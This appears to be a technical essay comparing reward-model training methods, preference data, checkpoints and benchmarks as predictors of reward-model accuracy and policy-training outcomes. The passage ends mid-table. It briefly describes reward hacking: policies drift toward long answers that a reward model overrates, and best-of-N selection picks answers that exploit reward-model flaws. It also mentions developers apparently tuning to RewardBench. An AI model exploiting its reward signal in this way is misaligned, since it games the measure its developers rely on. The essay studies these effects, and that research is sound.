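How well a benchmark predicts reward-model accuracy may depend on the training method. Ahrabian and colleagues trained the same 40 base models by regression and by the Bradley–Terry method, and the two sets of RewardBench scores correlate at only 0.37. Changing the preference data or the training settings can also change which base model performs best.

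### The same 40 base models under two methods

The figure of 0.37 is calculated from the paper's full results tables, which give each base model's overall score under each method. The Spearman correlation is 0.31, right at the threshold for significance, so the ranking under one method is a poor guide to the ranking under the other. The two top fives share only Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The two top tens share four models, whereas unrelated rankings would share 2.5 on average.

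Falcon3 10B ranked third with regression training (85.9) but tied for 33rd with Bradley–Terry training (57.7). Phi-3 small rose from 30th with regression (72.4) to second with Bradley–Terry (74.1). It is one of only three base models that scored higher with Bradley–Terry training. The other 37 scored higher with regression, and the average gap across all 40 was 13 points.

The next table breaks the comparison down by the parts of RewardBench. Guessing would score 50.

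| Part of RewardBench | Average with regression | Average with Bradley–Terry | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.3 | 73.5 | −0.09 |
| Chat Hard | 58.1 | 49.2 | 0.49 |
| Safety | 75.9 | 61.1 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning | 75.2 | 66.4 | 0.28 |
| Overall | 75.6 | 62.6 | 0.37 |

Half of the Bradley–Terry reward models did worse than guessing on Chat Hard. On Chat, the easiest part, the two methods gave unrelated rankings.

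The paper doesn't specify how the reward models behind the benchmark correlations of 0.8 and above were trained. Its note on Chat scores fits only the regression runs, so these correlations almost certainly describe regression reward models too and are not direct evidence about Bradley–Terry models.

Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the regression scores and is related to the Bradley–Terry scores only through what the two sets of scores have in common. Its correlation with the Bradley–Terry scores would then be roughly 0.8 × 0.37, or 0.30, and the chance of choosing the better of two base models would drop from about 80% to 60%.

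That assumption could be wrong, since the two known correlations are consistent with any correlation from −0.26 to 0.85. But it works well for parameter count, the one strong predictor whose values appear in the paper. The logarithm of the parameter count correlates at 0.79 with the regression scores, so the product rule gives a correlation of 0.29 for Bradley–Terry training, close to the actual 0.28.

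### Different abilities or unreliable training?

One possible explanation is that the two methods draw on different abilities of the base model, in which case developers would need different benchmarks for each. Another is that the Bradley–Terry runs were unreliable, and random error changed a ranking that would otherwise have been similar to the regression one. Ahrabian and colleagues report "much more overfitting and instability" with Bradley–Terry training, which supports the second explanation.

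A large difference in the abilities required would be surprising. Both methods start from the same network and reward it for giving better answers higher scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the paper that added people's choices to the HelpSteer2 ratings, compared the methods on a single base model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They also tried a "scaled" Bradley–Terry loss:

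loss = −m × ln P(chosen answer preferred)

Here m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether people found the chosen answer slightly better, better or much better. A pair with a strong preference therefore counts three times as much as a pair with a slight one.

| Training of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
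| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best version of each method performs about equally well. The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is well within the standard error of about 0.6 points due to the limited number of questions. Their result shows that a strong base model can do well under both methods, but finding out whether the methods rank base models in the same order would require testing several of them.

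Ahrabian and colleagues' own tables don't support their suggestion that the gap between the methods shrinks as base models get stronger. They name Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B as examples, but the gap was 10.4 points for Qwen and 15.8 for Gemma, against an average of 13. It was also much larger for base models with over 6 billion parameters (16 points on average) than for those under 3 billion (5 points), partly because many of the small models did badly under both methods.

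The Bradley–Terry runs may have been too short. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which raters disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, which left 6,766 pairs for training. One pass through them in batches of 64 gives only about 106 updates, and the learning rate was still rising during the first 20. Regression training made two passes through roughly 20,000 rated answers, or about 600 updates if each batch held 64 answers. Llama 3.2 1B scored 89.9 after Bradley–Terry training on a far larger dataset, so the method can work well even on small base models.

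Some Bradley–Terry runs clearly failed. Falcon3 10B scored 95.5 on Chat with regression but 53.1 with Bradley–Terry training, barely above guessing on questions that almost any working reward model gets right. Nine of the 40 Bradley–Terry models scored below 70 on Chat. Excluding them raises the overall correlation between the methods from 0.37 to 0.46, so obvious failures account for only a small part of the disagreement.

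### How random error weakens a correlation

Less obvious errors could still matter. Random error in either set of scores pulls their correlation towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that doesn't come from random error. A team could estimate it by training every reward model a second time and correlating the two sets of scores.

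Suppose the two methods rank base models similarly, with a true correlation of 0.8. If the regression scores have a reliability of 0.95 and the Bradley–Terry scores have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.5), or about 0.55.

We can also reverse the formula to find how unreliable the Bradley–Terry scores would have to be to produce the observed 0.37. The table again assumes a reliability of 0.95 for regression. The last column converts the required reliability into a typical random error, using the Bradley–Terry scores' standard deviation of 5.4 points.

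| True correlation between the methods | Reliability of the Bradley–Terry scores | Random error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.7 |

If the true correlation were 0.8, random error would have to account for more than three-quarters of the variance in the Bradley–Terry scores, and the typical error would be almost 5 points.

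Errors of that size occur when developers fine-tune language models on little data. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied only the random seeds, which set the new layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. On two small datasets, the models often did no better than a model that always gives the most common answer. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned with five seeds per task. On the task where accuracy varied most, the standard deviation was about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2).

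Reward models trained on more data seem to score more consistently. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models with identical settings. One pair scored 72.9 and 71.9 on RewardBench 2, and the other 60.0 and 59.1. On the original RewardBench, the differences were 0.3 and 0.1 points. Each of these models was trained on at least 270,000 pairs, about 40 times as many as in the 40-model study.

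Choosing which copy of a reward model to keep adds another source of error. With ten learning rates and a saved copy every 20 updates, each base model had about 50 Bradley–Terry candidates. The validation set in *HelpSteer2-Preference* has 352 pairs, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The copy with the highest validation accuracy could easily have ranked first by chance.

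Ahrabian and colleagues didn't repeat their runs with other seeds, so we can't measure the random error directly. But closely related base models give a rough upper limit on it. The 40 models include 17 pairs of successive versions of about the same size, such as Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.2. A random error of 4.8 points would by itself make the Bradley–Terry scores in a pair differ by 5.4 points on average. They differ by only 3.4 points on average, and some of that must come from real improvements between versions.

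These differences suggest a random error of at most about 3 points, which would put the true correlation between the methods no higher than about 0.46. The error estimate may be too low, because failed runs tend to score in the 50s whatever the base model, so two related models that both failed will look more alike than they should.

Random error therefore probably explains only part of the disagreement. The failures also cluster by model family, which chance alone wouldn't produce. All four Falcon3 models scored between 54 and 59 with Bradley–Terry training, although their regression scores ranged from 53.9 to 85.9. All three Mistral 7B models scored between 54 and 58 with Bradley–Terry training, compared with 73.6 to 78.9 with regression.

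The most likely explanation is that this short Bradley–Terry recipe suited some families and not others. The others may have needed more updates or a learning rate outside the range searched. If so, the two methods might agree much better with longer training, but these results don't show whether they would. Developers planning a similarly short run can't count on general benchmarks to predict which families will train well.

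### Other training objectives

Developers can also use many variations on the two methods. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with ordinary classification and generally got better reward models, using five seeds for each comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used clues to how strongly people preferred an answer, such as how quickly they chose it. In simulations, it matched Bradley–Terry training with only 61–83% as much data. A prediction based on plain Bradley–Terry training could therefore be too low for a developer who uses a better objective.

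Changing the training objective can also alter the scores while leaving accuracy almost the same. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 small reward models on about 100,000 pairs, using Bradley–Terry training and four modified versions of it. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training treats the chosen answer as certainly better. Lin and colleagues also tried soft targets, which might set the desired probability at 0.8 when the choice is close.

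For each of the five objectives, the accuracy of reward models trained with soft targets was within one percentage point of that of models trained with ordinary targets. But the average gap between the scores of two answers was 78% to 93% of its usual size, depending on the objective and how the team assigned the targets. The objective also affected which targets most reduced the scores' sensitivity to edits in length, sentiment and agreement with the user. A benchmark that predicted accuracy perfectly wouldn't reveal these differences. All 60 models started from the same base model, so the experiment doesn't test whether the objectives would rank base models differently.

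A larger change in training method can make a good base model unsuitable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct for its Bradley–Terry reward models. It then tried the same model as the starting point for a generative reward model, which writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. This didn't work, so it switched to a related model that had already learned to reason before responding.

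### Preference data can change the order

The training data can change the ranking of base models even when the method stays the same. The table shows the best RewardBench 2 scores that Malik and colleagues got from three base models when they trained on each of two sets of preference pairs and on both combined.

| Base model | Tulu pairs only | Skywork pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
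| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |

Llama beat Qwen by about six points on either collection alone, but Qwen led by half a point when the team combined them. That lead means little, because the two Llama runs with identical settings differed by a full point. The loss of Llama's six-point lead is harder to explain by chance.

Most of Qwen's improvement came from Ties, the part of the test in which several answers are equally right. Its score there was 62.4 with the Tulu pairs, 56.0 with the Skywork pairs and 87.6 with both. Ties has only 102 prompts but makes up a sixth of the overall score. Without Ties, Llama would still lead by 1.8 points on the combined data, down from 5.5 on the Tulu pairs and 4.1 on the Skywork pairs.

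Qwen and Tulu 3 8B SFT switched order more clearly. The Tulu model was 2.2 points ahead with the Skywork pairs alone, but Qwen led by 5.1 points with both collections. The order still reverses without Ties, though Qwen's lead is then only 0.6 points.

On some subjects, the choice of training data matters more than the choice among these base models. The three reward models scored between 69 and 75 on Factuality when trained on the Tulu pairs, but between 60 and 63 when trained on the Skywork pairs. The Skywork pairs gave better results on Focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question. They raised Llama's score from 76.2 to 92.3 and the Tulu model's from 71.3 to 93.7.

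A benchmark that reflects a base model's factual knowledge could therefore seem more or less useful depending on the preference data. With the Skywork pairs, the three base models scored within 2.3 points of one another on Factuality, so there was very little difference for a benchmark to predict.

### Learning rate and number of passes

Training settings can matter as much as the base model. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on the Tulu pairs with three learning rates and one, two or three passes through the data:

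| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The scores range from 49.8 to 63.5 even though all nine settings use the same base model and data. This 13.7-point spread is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the three base models in the previous table when trained on both collections. The nine settings average 57.9, which is 5.6 points below the best.

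The effect of additional passes also depends on the learning rate. A second pass helped at the two lower learning rates, but at the highest, each additional pass made the reward model worse, probably because it was already overfitting. A search over learning rates with the number of passes fixed, like the one in the 40-model study, can therefore miss the best combination.

The number of passes also affects comparisons between base models. At the middle learning rate, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 63.4 after one pass on the same data, 3.4 points ahead of the Tulu model. After two passes, its lead was only 0.2 points, because the Tulu model had gained 3.5 points and Qwen only 0.3. A developer who trained for one pass, as is common, would have seen Qwen as the clear winner.

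The best settings differ between base models, so a fair comparison has to tune the settings for each model, and it should give each the same number of runs. Suppose every run had a random error of one point. The best of ten equally good runs would score about 1.5 points above the average run, while the best of two would score only 0.6 above it. That difference of 0.9 points could easily change which of two similar base models scores higher.

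Error bars often leave out this variation between runs and reflect only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar suggested.

A prediction of reward-model accuracy should therefore specify the training method, the preference data and how many tuning settings the developer will try for each base model. For example, the formula that Ahrabian and colleagues fitted to four benchmarks and model size appears to predict the RewardBench score after two passes of regression training on HelpSteer2, with the best of ten learning rates. A developer who plans Bradley–Terry training on several hundred thousand preference pairs can use the formula for a first guess, but its published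 error of 3.2 points doesn't apply to that method and data.

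## Do later checkpoints and reasoning models make better reward models?

Instruction training makes a pretrained model a better starting point for a reward model. Later training stages raise public benchmark scores but don't consistently improve the resulting reward model. Reasoning models show a similar mismatch. In the only direct comparison with published figures, the reward model built on Qwen3 14B was slightly less accurate than the one built on the older Qwen2.5 14B, although Qwen3 14B scores higher on general benchmarks. A relation fitted to chat models from 2023 and 2024 may therefore give developers misleading predictions for current models.

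### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Developers have traditionally built reward models on a model that has learned to imitate example answers, but most released models now go through further stages. To compare the stages, researchers need a checkpoint from each, and few publishers release them. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, did so for a model that they trained from the pretrained-only Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

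1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers.
2. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.
3. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts mathematics problems and instructions with exact constraints, and earns a reward only if its answer passes a check.

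Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models on these checkpoints using regression training on HelpSteer2 and tested them on RewardBench. Malik and colleagues built theirs using Bradley–Terry training on the combined Tulu and Skywork pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2.

| Base model | RewardBench, regression | RewardBench 2, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
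| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Both columns show that instruction training helps. On RewardBench, SFT added 11.3 points, which Ahrabian and colleagues report as a relative increase of 15.5%. Most of the gain came from Safety, which rose by 20.2 points, and Chat Hard, which rose by 17.1. The team attributes this to the many examples of safe behaviour and complex conversation that a model sees in post-training. Chat hardly changed because the pretrained-only checkpoint already scored 93.9.

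The gain on RewardBench 2 was much smaller, at 3.3 points, possibly because of the amount of preference data. A reward model trained on 350,000 pairs can learn much of what SFT would have taught it, while one trained on about ten thousand depends more on what the base model already encodes. This is a guess, since the tests also differ.

Instruction training also helped Qwen. Malik and colleagues trained a reward model from the pretrained-only Qwen 2.5 7B that scored 68.2, and one from its chat version that scored 73.3. A reward model from Tulu 3 8B after SFT also scored 68.2, so choosing a different pretrained model can raise the score as much as a round of instruction training.

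### Do the later stages do harm?

The RewardBench score fell by 2.6 points from SFT to DPO and by another 1.4 after reinforcement learning. The RewardBench 2 score rose by half a point from SFT to DPO and did not change after reinforcement learning.

Almost half of the drop on RewardBench came from the Reasoning category, where the score fell from 85.8 to 78.5, slightly below the pretrained-only checkpoint's 79.1. Ahrabian and colleagues call this surprising because the last training stage was meant to improve mathematics. They note that most Reasoning pairs are about code and suggest that training on human preferences slightly degrades other abilities.

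The limited number of test questions cannot alone explain a four-point drop. But each score comes from a single tuned reward model, and all three checkpoints belong to one lineage. SFT also scored highest in the team's Bradley–Terry runs on the same checkpoints (62.1, 58.6 and 58.8), though Bradley–Terry training was unstable for many base models.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models on each set of preference pairs separately and on both together. The table shows their best overall scores on RewardBench 2.

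| Preference pairs | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu only | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Skywork only | 66.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Both | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 |

The SFT checkpoint scores slightly higher with either set alone and slightly lower with both. None of these gaps exceeds 1.5 points, and two runs with identical settings can differ by about one point. The SFT checkpoint also had the advantage of more tuning runs.

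The Tulu row is also complicated because Lambert and colleagues had already used those pairs for DPO, so the two later checkpoints were trained on them a second time as reward models. The repetition didn't produce a better reward model.

Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities gained in post-training carry over to the reward model. They note that most parts of the test improve after SFT while Safety falls, as it does in the Tulu models themselves. The evidence is thin. Safety fell from 89.8 to 86.0 after DPO when they trained on both sets, but rose slightly with either set alone. Mathematics rose by 4.9 points (nine of 183 questions) with both sets, but fell by 2.8 with the Skywork pairs.

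Reward models built from the final checkpoint usually scored lower than those built from the SFT checkpoint on RewardBench's Chat Hard part and its successor in RewardBench 2, Focus. Both parts include answers that look good but don't address the request. Chat Hard scores fell from 70.8 to 65.6 under regression and from 53.9 to 38.6 under Bradley–Terry training. Focus scores fell from 93.7 to 86.3 with the Skywork pairs and from 88.9 to 84.8 with both the Skywork and Tulu pairs, but rose from 71.3 to 72.5 with the Tulu pairs alone. A developer who needs a reward model to catch such answers has some reason to try the SFT checkpoint first.

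The evidence that later training stages hurt reward models comes from one lineage and a small preference dataset, and the effect disappears with more data and a different test. Results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also cast doubt on the claim. Meta used DPO in training it too, yet the reward model built from it scored only one point lower than the one built from the Tulu SFT checkpoint on RewardBench, and 4.6 points higher on RewardBench 2.

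### Benchmark scores rise without the reward model improving

Public benchmarks are a misleading guide to which of these checkpoints would make the best reward model. Malik and colleagues report that Tulu 3 8B averages 54.1 on nine general benchmarks after SFT and 60.3 after DPO. The final model's published scores on what appear to be the same nine benchmarks average about 61. Reward-model accuracy fell or stayed level over the same stages.

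The largest Tulu model, with 405 billion parameters, shows where such a gain can come from. Lambert and colleagues published its scores after each stage:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
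| Average of nine, without safety | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |

AlpacaEval 2, the test of open-ended chat, accounts for about four-fifths of the rise in the average after DPO. The other scores barely moved, or fell. DPO seems mainly to have changed how the model writes its answers. A reward model doesn't write answers, so it may gain little from this change.

The same problem appears when we compare finished models of similar size. The next table shows some of Lambert and colleagues' benchmark results alongside the accuracy of the reward models from the other two studies.

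| | Tulu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.2 | 71.2 | 76.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.2 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 80.6 | 74.7 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 85.5 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 65.1 | 62.9 | 66.5 |
| Reward model on RewardBench, regression | 80.2 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| Reward model on RewardBench 2 | 68.7 | 72.8 | 73.3 |

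Qwen ranks first and Tulu last on both reward-model tests. Four of the 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval+, rank the models in the same order, and four others, including IFEval and safety, rank them in exactly the reverse order. Llama has the lowest benchmark average.

Three models are far too few to show which benchmarks to trust, since a random ordering of three has a one-in-six chance of being right. But Tulu does best on skills that its developers specifically trained. Its reinforcement learning stage, for instance, used instructions like those in IFEval. A benchmark would plausibly predict reward-model performance less well once developers had trained for it directly.

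This is consistent with a correlation of 0.8 across 40 base models. Those models differ in size, pretraining and age, whereas successive checkpoints of one model share all three, so a benchmark can measure only the effects of post-training.

### Qwen3 against Qwen2.5

Reasoning models have had much more post-training than Tulu 3. They learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which greatly improves their results in mathematics and coding. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested whether reasoning models also make good reward models. They needed a reward model for their own reasoning models, so they compared several candidates, using Bradley–Terry training on 82,000 preference pairs and testing on RewardBench.

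| Base model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 92.0 | 96.7 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 93.2 | 96.9 | 87.7 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 93.6 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 95.2 | 98.6 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, thinking mode | 46.4 | 29.1 | 46.3 | 61.0 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, non-thinking mode | 91.7 | 94.7 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 94.5 |

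Within Qwen2.5, accuracy rises with size. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters adds only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, but the 72-billion-parameter model makes about 40% fewer errors than the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues also found that smaller reward models scored answers more on style than on quality.

The earlier preference training of WorldPM's 72-billion-parameter model did not improve the reward model later built on it, which scored 94.1, about a point below the one built on the ordinary chat model.

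Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). A scalar reward model generates no text in either mode, so the choice presumably affects only how the developers format its input.

The thinking-mode result is weak evidence about Qwen3's ability. A score of 29 on Chat means that the reward model rated the weaker answer higher in about 70% of pairs, while a model that couldn't tell good answers from bad would score near 50. Wang and colleagues suspected that their preference data didn't suit thinking mode, and the score rose to 91.7 when they switched to non-thinking mode.

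The non-thinking result is the fairer test. It is 1.5 points below Qwen2.5 14B and about level with Qwen2.5 7B, which is half the size. Each score comes from a single run, so the 1.5-point gap could be partly chance. Wang and colleagues say that Qwen3 models consistently did worse than Qwen2.5 models of the same size. They say they also tried the 8-billion-parameter version, but they give figures only for the 14-billion one.

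Even a tie would be a poor result for public benchmarks, because their scores favour Qwen3 so clearly:

| Public benchmark | Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | Qwen3 14B, non-thinking | Qwen3 14B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) | 80.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 45.5 | 54.8 | 64.0 |
| IFEval | 81.0 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult open-ended requests) | 68.3 | 86.3 | 91.7 |
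| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 90.0 | 96.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming contests) | 21.9 | 29.0 | 63.5 |

Alibaba has published scores for both models on 23 benchmarks, and Qwen3 in non-thinking mode is ahead on all of them. A developer who chose a base model by any one of these benchmarks would end up with the less accurate reward model.

The detailed scores don't fit well with Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that Qwen3's training concentrated on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code at the expense of general human preferences. If the hypothesis were right, Qwen3 should keep up on RewardBench's Reasoning part, which consists of mathematics and code, and fall behind on the other parts. But it trails by 2.1 points on Reasoning, about as much as on Chat and Safety, and is level on Chat Hard. Its 18-point lead on Arena-Hard, which was designed to reflect people's preferences, also counts against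 the hypothesis.

The two generations differ in pretraining data as well as post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. A cleaner test would be to build reward models on the same model before and after its reasoning training, as the two teams did with Tulu 3.

The Skywork reward models are a second example. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored about six points higher on RewardBench 2 than the one built on Qwen3 8B, although Qwen3 beats Llama on all of the same 23 benchmarks. The reward models built on the two families' smaller models scored about the same.

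Reasoning models may be better suited to generative reward models, which can use their reasoning ability because they write a critique before giving a judgment. *ReasonGRM* (2025) started from QwQ, another of Alibaba's reasoning models. A first round of reinforcement learning raised its RewardBench accuracy by 1.55%, and fine-tuning on selected chains of reasoning added another 1.68%. These figures show that QwQ improves with training, but not that it is a better starting point than an ordinary chat model.

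### Can a relation from 2024 predict current models?

The correlation of 0.8 comes from 40 base models, none of which is a reasoning model. The newest dates from December 2024, and several changes since then could weaken the relation.

A current model may have two scores on the same benchmark. Qwen3 14B, for example, gets 29.0 on LiveCodeBench in non-thinking mode and 63.5 in thinking mode. The non-thinking score is probably the better guide for a scalar reward model, because a scalar reward model judges an answer in a single pass without writing anything first. But publishers often emphasise the thinking score. Wang and colleagues report reasoning benchmarks for their finished 8-billion-parameter model only in thinking mode, although it also has a non-thinking mode.

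Some older benchmarks are also close to saturation, so most candidates score near the top and differ little. In Lambert and colleagues' 2024 comparison, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had MMLU scores from 68.2 to 76.6. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 comparison, five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters scored from 82.6 to 85.1. The standard deviation in the newer comparison is about a quarter as large, which would cut a correlation of 0.8 to roughly 0.3 by the formula for range restriction. This estimate somewhat overstates the problem, because four of the five newer models descend from Qwen3 and would score similarly on any test.

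Harder benchmarks still separate these models, with scores on LiveCodeBench v6 ranging from 58.3 to 74.6, but much of that range comes from post-training. Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model and Qwen3 8B started from the same pretrained checkpoint, yet they differ by 12.8 points on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 0.7 on MMLU. The Tulu results give little reason to expect such gains to carry over to a reward model.

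Training for a particular benchmark can have an even larger effect. The same model scored 70.8 on IFEval after supervised fine-tuning and 90.2 after a series of reinforcement learning stages, one of which trained it to follow exact instructions. IFEval is one of the five features in Ahrabian and colleagues' regression. Any formula that gives it a positive weight would predict that the later checkpoint makes a much better reward model, but nobody has shown that it does.

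Contamination is a different problem, in which test questions or close copies end up in the training data and raise scores without improving ability. The ranking would not change if every model's score rose equally, but some rise more than others. Suppose real ability varies with a standard deviation of 4 points on a benchmark, and the boosts from leaked questions vary with a standard deviation of 3. If the boosts are unrelated to ability and to reward-model accuracy, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. A correlation of 0.8 between ability and reward-model accuracy then becomes a correlation of 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64 between observed scores and reward-model accuracy.

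Developers can check for leaked test questions by comparing the test questions with the training data. Lambert and colleagues did this for Tulu 3 and also kept a second set of benchmarks that they didn't consult during development. Outsiders can't repeat the check for models whose training data is unpublished.

Reward-model benchmarks can become less reliable in the same way. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. They checked the prompts in RewardBench 2 for overlap with twenty common benchmarks.

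Scores on RewardBench are also approaching the maximum. Excluding the failed thinking-mode run, all the Qwen reward models in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored between 91.7 and 95.2. This 3.5-point range is about a tenth of the range across the 40 older base models with regression training. A new study of current base models would therefore need a harder test, such as RewardBench 2.

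## Does reward-model accuracy show how useful a reward model will be?

Accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but a much poorer guide to how well it trains a policy. Very inaccurate reward models harm training. In the most detailed published experiment, however, accuracy stopped mattering above a fairly low level, and the most accurate reward models gave some of the worst results because they came from a different base model than the policy. A developer who picks a base model purely for its predicted accuracy could therefore end up with a worse policy.

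### Picking the best of 16 answers

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. If six of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are right, a random pick is right 37.5% of the time, but the user always gets a right answer if the reward model scores any of the six highest. RewardBench 2 tests a similar kind of selection, using sets of four answers.

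Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each one choose among 16 answers that Tulu 3 8B SFT had written to each prompt from seven general benchmarks, including MATH, IFEval and HumanEval+. They then calculated the benchmark scores that each reward model's choices would have earned. The average of these scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Among the sections of RewardBench 2, Factuality correlated most closely with the benchmark results, and Math correlated well with results on the mathematics and coding benchmarks.

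That correlation depends partly on having a weak model write the answers. The team also considered using the finished Tulu 3 8B and the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but these models were right so often that picking one of 16 answers no longer separated good reward models from bad ones. Accuracy probably matters less when a developer's model already answers most prompts well.

More answers don't always help, either. A larger N makes the set more likely to contain a right answer, but also more likely to contain one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Frick, Li and colleagues tested up to 32 answers per prompt in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). On the short Python problems of MBPP+, many reward models began to pick worse answers as the number grew. One reward model with 340 billion parameters scored a correct program above an incorrect one from the same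 language model only 49% of the time.

### Seventeen training runs

A reward model's task is harder in policy training than in an accuracy test. The policy's answers change as it learns, so the reward model may soon be scoring text unlike anything in its training data or in the test. If it overrates long answers, for example, the policy will gradually produce longer ones.

Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of their reward models, using the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine general benchmarks. The table groups the runs by reward-model type.

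| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with preference data that covers the policy's prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately spoiled | 3 | 6.1, 21.9 and 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

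The team deliberately weakened the three reward models in the second row by reversing preferences in their training data. The worst ranked the good answer first in only 6% of cases, far below chance, and lowered the policy's score by 16 points.

In the first row, accuracy made almost no difference. The nine reward models span nearly 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of each other. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score, 55.6. All nine policies did about as well as DPO on the same preference data, which reached 60.3.

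A single correlation for all 17 runs would be misleading. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and the policy's average, calculated from the published scores, is 0.72, but it is positive entirely because of three spoiled reward models that nobody would use. Without them, it is −0.72, mostly because of the Llama group. Best-of-16 results for the remaining 14 reward models still correlate with RewardBench 2 at 0.66.

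The nine matched runs could look more alike than they were because each score comes from the best checkpoint that the team found during training, across several settings. A policy that improved and then collapsed would still get a good score. The nine benchmarks may also miss differences in open-ended writing, where developers rely most on reward models.

### When the reward model and the policy have different lineages

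The Llama runs matter most for choosing a base model. The next table compares reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on the same data, at the same learning rate, for a single pass. The last two columns average different sets of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within each column.

| Base model of the reward model | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy training |
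|---|---|---|---|---|
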